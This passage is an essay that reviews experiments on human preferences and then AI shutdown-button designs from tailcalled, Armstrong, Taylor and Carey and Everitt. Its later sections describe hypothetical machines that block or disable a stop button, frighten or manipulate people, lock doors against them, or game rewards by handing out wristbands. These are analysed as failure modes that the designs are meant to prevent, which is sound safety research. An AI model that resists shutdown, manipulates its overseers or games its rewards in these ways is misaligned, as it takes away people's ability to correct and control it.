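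The experimenters explained the inconsistency to the 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about this trading scheme. The other two refused and insisted that their answers expressed how they felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people calculate differently in each task. To set a price, a person starts from the amount she could win, since it is already in dollars, and then lowers it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. When she chooses between bets, she has no such starting point. Their second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The difference between the possible losses had a correlation of 0.82 with how many people chose the safe bet, but had no effect on prices. The ratio between the possible winnings affected prices but had almost no correlation (−0.03) with choices. If people used a single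 scale of value for both tasks, each of these factors should have affected both prices and choices.

Economists tried to eliminate the effect. Collins and James (2015) report that it survived the changes of method that David Grether and Charles Plott introduced in 1979. James Cox and Grether did reduce it in 1996, when they replaced private pricing with markets in which several people took part. People may have learned from the markets what a bet was worth to them, or they may only have learned to give consistent answers.

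The reversals are good evidence that no single function describes how people value bets. They hardly suggest that people have no values, because everyone in these experiments wanted to win money and avoid losing it, and either calculation would have led them to reject a plainly worse bet. Someone who believes people have true preferences can reply that choices measure them more accurately than prices do. That may be right, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

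### Orderly prices with an arbitrary starting point

Most people are unfamiliar with bets, so perhaps their values are more definite for things they buy. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. A random draw decided which answer would count, and some students really bought something.

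Although the digits have nothing to do with keyboards, the fifth of the class with the highest numbers offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. For every product, people with numbers above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than people with numbers below it. They still seemed to know which of two similar products they valued more, even though they didn't know how much each was worth to them. Over 95 per cent of the class valued the keyboard above a cheaper trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one.

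Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person often starts with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose Mira would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, and for no particular reason she says yes. If she remembers that answer and wants to be consistent, she has to offer more than $25 for the rare wine. Her later prices will be in a sensible order, although her first answer could easily have been different.

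This makes consistency a poor way to recognise real preferences. A person who remembered all her choices and stuck to them could pass Samuelson's test indefinitely, even if her scale began as an accident. Random choices can also look orderly. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from the baskets they could afford would still buy less of a good when its price went up.

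The students may have been guessing at market prices, so Ariely and colleagues ran a second experiment with something that has no market price, a high-pitched scream through headphones. They played 30 seconds of it to 132 people so that everyone knew what it was like. Before hearing it, one group read that they would have to say whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another group read the same question with 50 cents, and a third saw no figure. Over nine trials, everyone then named the payment they would need to hear 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise. On average, the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents, the 10-cent group asked for 40, and the group that had seen no figure asked for 44. The difference persisted across the trials.

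In a later paper reporting three studies, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

Researchers still dispute how people arrive at such valuations. In the *decision by sampling* model, the value someone places on a sum of money depends on how it ranks among the sums she has in mind. Five dollars would then feel like more to Mira after a morning of comparing egg prices than after a morning of comparing car prices. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* examines this model.

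Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects of this size. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found that the arbitrary number had very little influence with ordinary goods and none with bets. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated one of the original studies and reported that they could not reproduce its result. On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, answered that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones and that the team had misread them.

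A threefold difference among 55 students in one classroom is therefore a poor guide to how arbitrary prices are in general, though the direction of the finding is more believable than its size. The finding is also separate from preference reversals, which come from experiments with bets. Fudenberg and colleagues could not shift the prices people put on bets at all, but a person may price a bet consistently and still choose another bet that they price lower.

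Of the three claims, the original result best fits the claim that people's values are settled in some matters and open in others. The order of the two wines was settled for nearly everyone, but the exchange rate between wine and money was not. An observer could have inferred the order from either half of the class, but any exchange rate they inferred would mostly have reflected the students' social security numbers.

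### Defending a choice one did not make

The reasons Mira gives for her choices may not show what she values either. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. When they didn't notice, they usually explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

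Choices between faces on cards matter little, so the group also tested people's choices of food and their moral views. In a supermarket, 180 shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then tried their favourite again after the experimenters had secretly switched it for the other one. They detected no more than a third of the switches. In 2012 Hall and colleagues gave 160 people a survey on moral questions, then reversed the meaning of two statements without telling them. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and many argued for it.

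Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013, but had an interviewer help people recall in detail how they had made some of their choices. After this help, people detected 80 per cent of the switches. Many of them evidently had access to their reasons but hadn't examined them.

People who fail to notice a switch may still have had a definite preference. A shopper may prefer ginger jam to lime but miss the switch because she pays little attention to the second spoonful and trusts the person serving it. The experiments most directly show that people's explanation of a choice is weak evidence of what they chose. This is a problem for any method that relies on stated reasons to separate Mira's values from her lapses.

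In a 2014 follow-up experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues let people choose between the same faces again. People had become more likely to pick the face they wrongly believed they had chosen the first time. A preference that a card trick can change was probably not a strong one, so the result supports openness in small matters, but nobody has shown that the same method can remove people's dislike of toothache.

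### Is there a rational Mira underneath?

Economists who advise governments need a way to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Many of those who work on this problem, known as *behavioural welfare economics*, treat some choices as errors and look for the preferences that remain after correcting them. The best reason to think this is possible is that people seem to regard some of their own choices as mistakes. Nine of the eleven gamblers whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed an answer once they understood that their answers conflicted.

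Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a cautious version of this approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They count x as better for a person than y only if she never chooses y in any situation where x is available. A situation includes its *frame*, meaning details such as the order of the options that affect her choice but that the economist thinks should make no difference to her welfare. If Mira always takes fresh cake over mouldy cake, however the shop displays them, the rule ranks fresh cake higher. It doesn't rank cake against no cake, because she has chosen each over the other at different times. Similarly, a machine could consult the set S of reward functions and rank two options only where every member agrees.

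A single unusual choice can stop the rule from ranking two options. If Mira once eats mouldy cake in the dark, the rule no longer ranks fresh cake above mouldy. Bernheim and Rangel allow the economist to discard situations in which the person misread the facts. That seems right in Mira's case, but the economist has to judge each time what counts as a misreading.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue against the whole project of trying to recover a person's true preferences from flawed choices. They argue that behavioural welfare economists picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and suppose that the agent's preferences would show if the shell stopped interfering. They say no psychological theory supports this picture. To test it, they imagine someone with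 ordinary human feelings who never makes an error in reasoning, and ask whether his preferences would stay the same across contexts.

Suppose Mira buys lunch at a canteen and takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. A perfect reasoner with her feelings would know that the display affects what she wants, but might still want cake when she sees it first. Wanting it would not be an error, so removing Mira's errors won't show which she prefers regardless of the display.

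Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that economists don't need an inner agent. They can ask what a person would prefer if she weren't making a particular mistake, without supposing that she had this preference all along. The reply works when correcting the mistake has a definite result. If Mira buys a cake because she misread "sugar-free" on the box, we can easily say what she would have done otherwise. Hausman's question has no single answer in the canteen case, because no correction leads to one.

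Purification therefore remains useful for some behaviour. This also explains the two gamblers who refused to change their answers. Nobody can say whether they missed an error or saw everything and had no single preference.

### Values as the best interpretation

Infante and colleagues object to the idea of a hidden thing inside the person, but some philosophers had already argued that having a value doesn't require one. According to *interpretivism*, a person has whatever beliefs and desires the best overall interpretation of her assigns. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair has a centre of gravity that affects whether it tips over, although nobody could find it by cutting the chair open.

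David Lewis stated the problem precisely in 1974. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He answered with a list of constraints on the interpreter, who must, for example, give Karl beliefs that someone with his evidence could reasonably have and desires that make sense of what he does. Donald Davidson argued at about the same time that an interpreter has to find a person mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards, because otherwise the interpreter would have no reason to think the person has beliefs at all. Principles like these rule out the reward function for Mira that is zero everywhere and the one under which she hates everything she does.

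Interpretivism is attractive because it explains how people can learn what others value without seeing their brains, as Mira's friends have done. But two interpretations may do equally well. Lewis insisted that if two ever satisfied every constraint perfectly, this would show only that a constraint was missing. He accepted, though, that if no interpretation satisfied them all, several might compromise in different ways, with nothing to decide between them. Mira's evenings are closer to this second case, since one interpretation has to discount her regrets and another has to discount her choices. Davidson and Dennett were less worried about ties, which Davidson compared to measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. But those readings convert into each other, whereas a machine shopping for Mira would buy different groceries depending on which interpretation it used.

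Stuart Armstrong similarly says that dividing a person into a planner and a reward is a stance we take towards her, rather than a natural fact about the world. People take this stance so easily that the division seems obvious, but he thinks the stance would be very hard to write in code. If he is right, an interpretivist can't just tell a machine to find the best interpretation, but must also give it the standards by which people judge interpretations.

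### Turchin's denial

The view closest to the one in tailcalled's parenthesis is that of Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival. He argued in 2019 that human values do not exist as a definite object, and that the phrase is a convenient description which observers impose on a much messier mind. We could look for Mira's values in her choices, her statements, her feelings or her brain, but these give different answers, and there is no accepted rule for choosing among them. The experiments on bets and on choice blindness strengthen this argument by giving it experimental support.

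The argument still doesn't fully support its conclusion. If there were nothing to measure, the measures should conflict everywhere, but Mira's choices, words and feelings all indicate that she would rather not break her leg. The measures conflict when the options are close, unfamiliar or hard to compare. Turchin might answer that a description can be accurate about broken legs even if no object called "values" exists, and an interpretivist would agree. But then denying that values exist leaves a designer in roughly the same position as interpretivism does, with a description that is reliable only in some cases.

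People worry about machines that misunderstand human values because they expect such machines to do things that would be bad for people. Anyone who denies that people have any values needs another way to explain why those things would be bad. They could appeal to pain, but that leaves out much of what people mind losing.

### How one value can predict another

People often know what others want in situations that have never come up. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He has no record of how the cousin behaves around scorpions, but he can infer this from other things that almost anyone wants, such as staying healthy and avoiding injury.

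He is addressing what he calls the *value generalization problem*. A person can reveal her attitude to only a small part of what she cares about, but a powerful machine could affect the rest, including through unprecedented technologies and disasters. If human values had no structure, the machine would have to guess her attitude to the rest. Statistics about other people help predict which songs someone will like, but they don't help when a situation is very personal or entirely new.

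de Font-Reaulx replies that values aren't a heap, because people value many things for what they lead to. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is what the person cares about in o for its own sake, and the sum covers the further outcomes x that she thinks o affects. The impact is the difference o makes, in her view, to the value she can expect from x. Suppose having flu counts as −100 for a woman called Miriam and not having it counts as 0. She believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. She can then expect −5 with the vaccination and −20 without it, so the vaccination is worth 15 to her even if she cares nothing for it in itself. The calculation treats o as an intervention in Miriam's own picture of the world.

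The inference also works in reverse, so a machine that sees Miriam get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu and would therefore probably welcome a better vaccine. According to de Font-Reaulx, inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss this because it represents a person by a single list of numbers. The list may show that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because it protects her from flu. A machine might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, much as one observer of Mira under the old recipe concluded that she disliked cake itself when she really disliked being tired.

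This account is persuasive about scorpions, even given the experiments on bets and wine. Those experiments altered the rate at which people trade one good for another, and nobody needs an exact rate to know that a scorpion in the bedroom is bad. But the cousin is easy to predict only because health, comfort and sleep all favour the same choice. When Mira's health and pleasure conflict, the formula requires r for each, and if she has never settled those numbers, the formula's structure can't supply them. The structure can still narrow the problem, since an observer who knows what Mira thinks cake does to her has fewer open questions than one who treats every evening separately.

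The backward step also depends on knowing why Miriam acts. She may have been vaccinated because her employer insisted. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs. Should a machine bring cigarettes to someone who smokes only because he thinks they are harmless? The formula can be used to calculate the value of smoking with either his beliefs or true ones, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

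### Reasons instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that people build preferences out of reasons and values when a decision calls for them. Mira's preference for the fruit might come from a promise to a doctor, from thrift or from the memory of a bad night. A number attached to the fruit omits these reasons, so it can't be used to work out what she should do if her doctor's advice changes. Some values may also be impossible to place on one scale. Someone choosing between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may be unable to rank the two, even though they aren't equally good.

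They conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. A system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people it affects should work out these standards together. This fits the experimental evidence rather well. If people often make up their preferences on the spot, it makes sense to ask what a decent assistant would do while they do so. If Mira has just said she is trying to give up cake, a good shop assistant knows not to press it on her, even without knowing her reward function.

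A critic can answer that inferring the standards of a role raises the same problems as inferring a person's values. People disagree about what a good assistant does, and someone has to infer the standard from what they say and do. The standards may also give no guidance in new situations, where de Font-Reaulx's machine would need to generalise. Even so, the evidence about standards may be better than the evidence about Mira, because there are fewer roles than people, and people discuss the duties of a role more openly than their own trade-offs.

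### Values described in one's own terms

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points to a problem that would remain even if Mira's values were entirely settled. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he observes that people care about things as their own models of the world describe them. In the usual notation, Mira picks the action a with the highest

E[u(X) | do(a)],

where u is her utility function and E is the average according to her own model. The variables X, such as "my friend is happy" or "this is my grandmother's recipe", belong to that model. She never observes most of them directly. She infers them from what she sees, and can be wrong about them.

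A person may value something that matches no variable in a machine's model of the world. Suppose Mira's grandmother believed in the four humours and cared about keeping hers in balance. She may have ranked every state of balance with perfect consistency. A machine with a modern medical model can predict all her behaviour, but it can't balance her humours, because they don't exist. It could instead promote her health, which is presumably why she wanted the balance, or give her the feeling of balance, and these may require different diets.

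Wentworth's point is easy to overstate, because most of what people care about does correspond to something in the world. Mira and a physicist would agree about whether there is cake on the table, although the physicist could also describe it as atoms. Wentworth has also proposed that different minds tend to arrive at the same broad concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. If this is true, a machine's model should contain concepts of cakes, friends and perhaps happiness. Shared concepts are least likely for things that people value but whose meaning they dispute, such as dignity.

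The point also changes what it means for a value to be open. If Mira seems undecided about whether a machine-written letter from a friend is worth having, it may be because in her model of the world letters come from people, so the question has never arisen for her. Watching her read old letters wouldn't reveal an answer.

### Values that change while someone observes them

The experiments suggest that measuring a person's values often changes those values. Ariely and colleagues argue that the first price a person names becomes a precedent for later ones, so the first question partly creates the scale that the other questions measure. In Johansson and Hall's later work, people came to prefer a face because they believed they had chosen it. If a machine first asks Mira whether she would give up 50 slices of cake for one more year of good health, it may learn how she will answer from then on,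 but little about how she would have answered if it had started with 500.

The effect can build up when a machine acts every day. Suppose that in January Mira gets −1 from each evening with cake and 0 from each evening with fruit. If the machine brings cake every evening that month, she acquires a taste for it, and from February each evening with cake gives her 2. A machine that scores each evening by the values she has that evening will bring cake all year, because a year of cake scores −31 + 2 × 334 = 637 and a year of fruit scores 0. The same year of cake scores −365 by her January values.

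Going by her January values isn't safe either. A machine that applied the same rule to a child would preserve the child's taste for sweets by preventing the experience that teaches most adults to like olives. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring a system whose actions affect what people want. Each either rewarded some influence that people would object to or made the system too cautious to be of much use. To do better, a designer would need to know which changes Mira would accept, and she may decide that only after she has changed.

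## How can an AI depend on human choices without inferring values?

Mira may not know which changes in her tastes she would accept, but she can tell when she wants the shopping machine to stop. If its designers install a stop button in her kitchen, the machine can obey it without any information about why she pressed it. But it must leave the button within her reach, and a machine built to buy good groceries has an incentive to keep her from it, because it can't buy any while it is off.

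In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) says that designers in such a case want an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so.

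Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it scores 0.90 on an evening when Mira leaves it on and 0.95 on an evening when she presses a button to stop it. If she presses the button one evening in ten, it averages 0.905. If it frightens her into pressing every evening, it averages 0.95. If the designers cut the reward for shutting down to 0.85, the machine would do best by persuading her never to press the button.

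### The button proposal

In *Stop button*, tailcalled tries to remove both incentives with a pair of counterfactuals. Let B measure whether the button goes down and the machine shuts down within a short time, such as a minute. Let V measure how well the machine achieves its ordinary goal. The subscript s means "if people tried to press the button", and f means "if nobody did". The machine follows the policy with the highest

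B_s + V_f.

B_s is therefore high if the machine would shut down when Mira went to press the button, and V_f is high if it would shop well when she didn't.

Suppose B and V both run from 0 to 1, and the machine leaves the button usable. If Mira tried to stop the machine, she would succeed 95 per cent of the time, because she would occasionally slip on the wet floor. If nobody tried, the machine would score 0.90 for its shopping, losing a little because falling pans sometimes hit the button. Locking the button in a steel box would stop the pans from hitting it, but would also stop Mira from pressing it. The machine could also press the button itself every evening.

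| What the machine does | B_s | V_f | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button usable | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| Blocks the button | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Always presses it itself | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The machine does best if Mira can press the button but doesn't have to. It also gains nothing by changing what she wants. If it frightens her, she becomes more likely to press the button in reality, but the formula doesn't include how often she really tries, because B_s assumes that she tries and V_f assumes that she doesn't. If the machine spends an hour flattering her instead of shopping, V_f might fall to 0.89 and the total to 1.84.

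If flattering her took no effort, the total would stay at 1.85, so the formula gives the machine no reason either to influence her or to refrain. As tailcalled acknowledges, V itself may also give the machine reasons to hide things from people.

The result also depends on the scale of V. If V is k times as large, blocking the button gains 0.02k and loses 0.90, so the machine should block it whenever k is greater than 45. A commenter on the post similarly worried that if V could be very large compared with B, the machine would have a strong reason to disable anything that might shut it down by mistake. tailcalled agreed that designers would have to balance the two quantities against the harm from each kind of error.

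The post rates each term high or low in a series of scenarios. In one, people like the machine so much that they destroy the button, which makes B_s low. The machine would do better by persuading them to keep it. In another, the machine is turning the world into paperclips when people press the button, and it stops. Both terms are high, as they would be for a machine that had done only good, because the formula takes V as given, whether or not V is a good goal.

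### Why the attempt has to be an intervention

The designers can't get the same result by scoring the machine only on the evenings when Mira actually tries to stop it. Suppose she spends half her evenings at home, where she would succeed on 99 per cent of attempts, and half at a neighbour's house, where she would have to run back and would succeed on 91 per cent. Her average is 95 per cent. The machine could discourage her from trying when she is next door, and the measured success rate would rise to 99 per cent although the button would be no easier to reach.

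An intervention prevents this strategy. The designers set "tries to press the button" to "yes", so Mira tries every evening, including those at the neighbour's. The machine can then raise B_s only by making the button work better for her.

To evaluate such an intervention, the machine needs a model that can simulate the world, and the designers need to find which part of it represents Mira's attempt. tailcalled suggests building two linked models, one that predicts physical events and one that predicts people. Mira's body would connect them. The physical model would pass what she sees and hears to the person model, which would return her movements as forces on her body. To impose the counterfactual, the designers would replace the person model with one that tries to press the button, or one that never tries. tailcalled says nobody yet knows how to write such a model for the whole world, so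 the proposal assumes that future AI systems will have learned one.

Training would then start, roughly, with the designers choosing a situation, such as a Tuesday evening in the kitchen, and simulating it twice with the machine's current policy. In one simulation nobody tries to press the button, and the designers adjust the policy slightly to increase V. The other begins the same way, but partway through the designers switch to a person model that tries to press the button, and they adjust the policy to increase B. Because the switch comes partway through, the policy has no information at the start about which simulation it is in.

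In the post, tailcalled suggested letting people behave normally until the switch, but withdrew the suggestion in the comments. If the simulated Mira reacted to the machine for part of the evening, training could again reward the machine for influencing her.

The replacement model has to act like a person. If it always pressed the button with its left elbow, the machine might learn to let Mira stop it only that way. For a small test world on a grid, tailcalled suggests modelling the person more simply, as someone who seeks rewards but often acts at random, and giving a positive or negative reward for pressing the button.

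People can also try to stop a machine at many times and in many ways, and B_s is undefined until someone specifies which. In a follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), tailcalled therefore chooses one distribution over ways of trying and another over ways of not trying, and averages over both. If Mira would walk calmly to the button three quarters of the time, succeeding in 98 per cent of those cases, and would otherwise run in from the garden with muddy hands, succeeding in 86 per cent, B_s is again 0.95.

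### Why a real attempt counts

A machine that maximises B_s + V_f may seem to have no reason to respect an attempt to stop it unless an intervention caused that attempt. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI safety, raised this objection in the comments. He imagined such a machine preparing to kill everyone because its goal happens to require it. People notice and run for the button, but the machine locks the doors, on the grounds that they want to stop it for ordinary reasons and not because of an intervention.

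tailcalled replied that if Mira is already running for the button, an intervention that makes her try changes nothing. B_s is then the same as B, and a locked door reduces both. During training, a policy that locks doors would also be locking them in the simulations where people try to get in, and the adjustments would discourage it.

Because the designers score whole policies, a policy has to work in both simulations, and Mira's behaviour is the only evidence of which one it is in. The best policy therefore watches her and shuts down if she tries to press the button. tailcalled compares this to a machine that is always 50 per cent sure it should stop and that treats people's attempts to stop it as information about whether it should. The machine would act as if a coin toss had already decided whether it should stop and Mira's behaviour revealed the result. It has no reason to frighten her,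 because that couldn't change how the coin had landed.

Another option tailcalled considered is to score each action separately. The machine would then prepare for both cases at every moment and never conclude that it knew enough to destroy the button. But tailcalled expected this to have its own problems.

After a long exchange, Soares restated the idea by saying that a machine has no reason to deceive people about its purposes if it assumes that its actions don't affect whether they want to shut it down. He called this a worthwhile observation, but doubted that training would produce such a machine, since real people do react to what machines do.

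If the machine did work as intended, it could obey the button without knowing Mira's planner or her reward function. She might press it because her doctor called or because she is in a bad mood, and B_s would be the same either way. In tailcalled's design, she can press the button by mistake, for instance by falling on it, but she can't mistakenly want to press it.

This is a normative assumption, because the designers decide in advance that her attempt settles the matter. But they can write it down without a theory of which of her choices are lapses. They still need a reliable way to recognise an attempt. One commenter observed that the proposal is progress only if "wants to press the button" is easier to specify than other things a person might want, and thought it plausible but unclear that it is.

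### Setting values instead of attempts

In the 2021 comment, tailcalled applied the same method to values, by scoring the machine on simulated people with randomly drawn preferences. If U is the utility function that the designers draw, and H stands for the modelled person's preferences, the machine maximises the average, over all possible draws, of

E[U | do(H = U)].

This removes the incentive to change people's preferences, because the designers fix U before the machine acts. A machine that gave the simulated Mira a taste for cake would still have to satisfy the preferences the designers drew for her. But its only evidence of those preferences is her behaviour.

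Suppose half the simulated people value cake and half value their health. The machine watches each person for ten evenings, then brings cake or fruit, and scores 1 if it brings what the person values and 0 if it doesn't. If people choose what they value 80 per cent of the time, a machine that goes by the majority of each person's choices, and guesses when there is a tie, will be right for about 98 per cent of people.

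Suppose instead that the simulated people eat cake 80% of the time regardless of what they value, because those who value their health give in to temptation. What they eat then gives the machine no information about U, so it can do no better than guess, and it averages 0.5.

The real Mira also eats cake on eight evenings out of ten. If she values her health and the designers trained the machine only on people who usually choose what they value, it will bring her cake with great confidence. The designers can't detect this error from the machine's excellent training score, because they scored it on people who made the kind of mistakes they had assumed.

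The instruction do(H = U) therefore assumes a planner, which is an account of how a person with preferences U would behave. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that observation alone cannot determine that account. In the button version, the designers specify an act by the modelled person instead of preferences. The simulated people who follow their values and those who give in to temptation can use the same button, and a policy of shutting down when they try to press it scores equally well with both.

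The button version can work with less information because it requires less of the machine. It doesn't specify what the machine should buy on the evenings when Mira leaves it running. The designers still have to supply V, and if they want it to represent her values, they have to infer them.

*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* describes a design that falls between the two, using the example of a machine that orders food for a meeting. In each simulation, the designers pick a dish at random, make the simulated people say they want it and give random reasons, then reward the machine if that dish arrives. The machine has to understand what people ask for, but doesn't need to work out whether they are right to want it. tailcalled describes this as rewarding a causal connection between what people want and what happens. That connection becomes harder to maintain when people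 keep reacting to the machine's suggestions.

### Obeying people and knowing what they want

A machine that correctly inferred people's values could shut down at the right times without obeying anyone. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) illustrates this with a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Some users would be better off if it stopped, and the bot can manipulate what they ask for. It could manipulate the users and then do the opposite of what they say. With this policy, the bot infers each user's values and shuts down whenever it should.

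The bot's users do well as long as they care only about the conversation. If one of them changes and now cares only about whether the bot obeys, the same policy gives that user −1, while shutting down would have given 0. A policy that doesn't manipulate people and does what they ask would have adapted to the change.

Carey and Everitt prove a general version of this. They call a person *vigilant* if she asks for shutdown whenever letting the system continue would be worse by her own values. If a policy always obeys shutdown requests and ensures that she is vigilant, she does at least as well as she would have done with the system off. This remains true after any change in her values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant. They also prove that no other kind of policy guarantees this.

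The best-known method for inferring the right values is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that only the person knows and treats her actions as evidence of them. If she always gives the best instruction, the machine has an incentive to follow it. But Carey and Everitt cite results showing that the machine may ignore her instructions if she is less rational or if it started with wrong assumptions about what she might want. If such a machine modelled Mira as pressing buttons as erratically as she eats cake, it could treat her attempt to stop it as another lapse.

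### Compensating the machine

Stuart Armstrong proposed an earlier solution, *utility indifference*, in 2010. It changes the machine's rewards. The designers add a correction when someone presses the button, so that the machine's expected total reward is the same with or without a press. If an evening of shopping is worth 0.90 and a shutdown 0.95, the correction is −0.05. The expected reward is then 0.90 however often Mira presses, so the machine gains nothing by frightening or reassuring her.

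But until someone presses the button, the machine plans as if nobody ever will. Carey and Everitt point out that this gives it no reason to maintain equipment that only matters during a shutdown, or to avoid building other machines that won't stop. If a mouse chewed through the wire to Mira's button, this machine would gain nothing by repairing it. Under tailcalled's formula, the broken wire would cut B_s from 0.95 to about 0, so the machine would have a good reason to repair it.

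Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) later illustrated several related methods in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, using the example of a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. It can ask for identification, but loses a point each time. A human checks one visitor in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts a point from the robot for it. The robot later works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without.

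Half of the visitors are old enough, and two thirds of visitors look their age, whether or not they are old enough. For a visitor who looks too young, refusing a wristband is worth 0 on average. Giving one is worth about 0.99, because the robot will probably sell a drink and a human will probably never check. So the robot gives wristbands to everyone.

One remedy is to base the bar reward on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification, rather than on whether the visitor has one. The robot can't change this by handing out wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that it will then give wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. They call this a *policy counterfactual*, because it concerns what would have happened if the robot had followed another policy.

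They warn that this method is unsuitable if people are supposed to control the machine through the event in question. With Mira's button, the machine would act on what she would have done if it had behaved differently, even though she might be pressing the button now because of what it actually did.

One proposal is a *causal counterfactual*, in which a robot's reward at a bar counts only for the visitors a human checks. The robot can't influence whom the human picks or whether those people are old enough. But it can't tell in advance who will be checked, so it has to treat every visitor as if they might be.

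tailcalled distinguished the button proposal from Armstrong's by saying that Armstrong's counterfactuals are about the AI's values and tailcalled's own are about human behaviour. This is a fair description of utility indifference. The concert methods also work by changing the robot's reward, but their counterfactuals concern the robot's policy and events in the world, so the difference from tailcalled's proposal is smaller there.

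### Setting the button itself

The closest predecessor came from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, imagines a die that almost always does nothing. With a tiny probability ε, it activates an invisible mechanism that holds the button up, and with the same probability it activates one that pushes the button down. The machine can see the button but not the die. It cares about its ordinary goal U_a only when the die holds the button up, and about shutting down, U_b, only when the die pushes it down. If it gives both cases equal weight, it maximises

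½E[U_a | do(button up)] + ½E[U_b | do(button down)],

multiplied by ε, which makes no difference to its choices. The machine has no reason to press or block the button, because in the cases that matter to it, physical force has no effect.

Taylor then describes two ways this fails. The first is that, in the cases the machine optimises for, the button's position has nothing to do with whether anyone wants to press it. If Mira is walking towards the button, the machine will still accept a bet that assumes her intention makes no difference, so anyone with ordinary beliefs can win money from it. The second problem, which Taylor credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more dangerous. When the die holds the button up, people may press it, find that it doesn't move, and attack the machine with bombs instead. The machine therefore has a reason to manipulate them beforehand so that they won't.

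Moving the intervention from the button to the attempt seems to avoid the bombs, because when tailcalled's machine pursues its ordinary goal, nobody has tried to stop it and failed. It also gives the machine a reason to keep the button working, since a simulated attempt has to travel through the real wires. But the machine still makes bad bets. Soares noted that one could win money from it by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it starts acting frighteningly.

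Carey and Everitt analyse a version of Taylor's method that sets the person's request, called H, with H = 0 for a request to shut down. The machine maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N rewards its ordinary task and R_S penalises it for failing to shut down. With V for R_N and B for R_S, this has the same form as tailcalled's B_s + V_f. tailcalled wasn't sure that the button idea was original, and a commenter described Taylor's work as "quite similar".

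They prove that with a large enough penalty the machine will always obey, if obedience is possible and the best policies under this objective already keep the person vigilant and can stop without harming her. The method doesn't itself ensure vigilance, because it gives the machine no reason to tell Mira what she needs to know to press the button at the right time. Their definition of shutdown also covers any other machines the system has created, whereas tailcalled's B covers only the machine with the button.

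*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, in which Taylor also develops an idea of Chris Olah's, shows what can happen when a machine must choose an action before it sees whether the button is pressed. In the simplest example, the machine can make ten paperclips, after which people press the button, or shut down immediately, in which case they don't. It gets 10 for making the paperclips if the button stays up and 10 for shutting down if the button is pressed, but it must ignore its effect on the button.

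If p is the probability that someone presses the button, making paperclips is worth 10(1 − p) and shutting down is worth 10p. Neither choice is stable by itself, because making paperclips for certain would make p equal to 1 and shutting down for certain would make it 0. The machine has to choose between them at random, with equal probability. It then makes paperclips exactly when people will press the button, and shuts down exactly when they won't. tailcalled's machine can avoid this because it sees whether Mira is trying to press the button before it decides whether to stop.

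### Other places for the counterfactual

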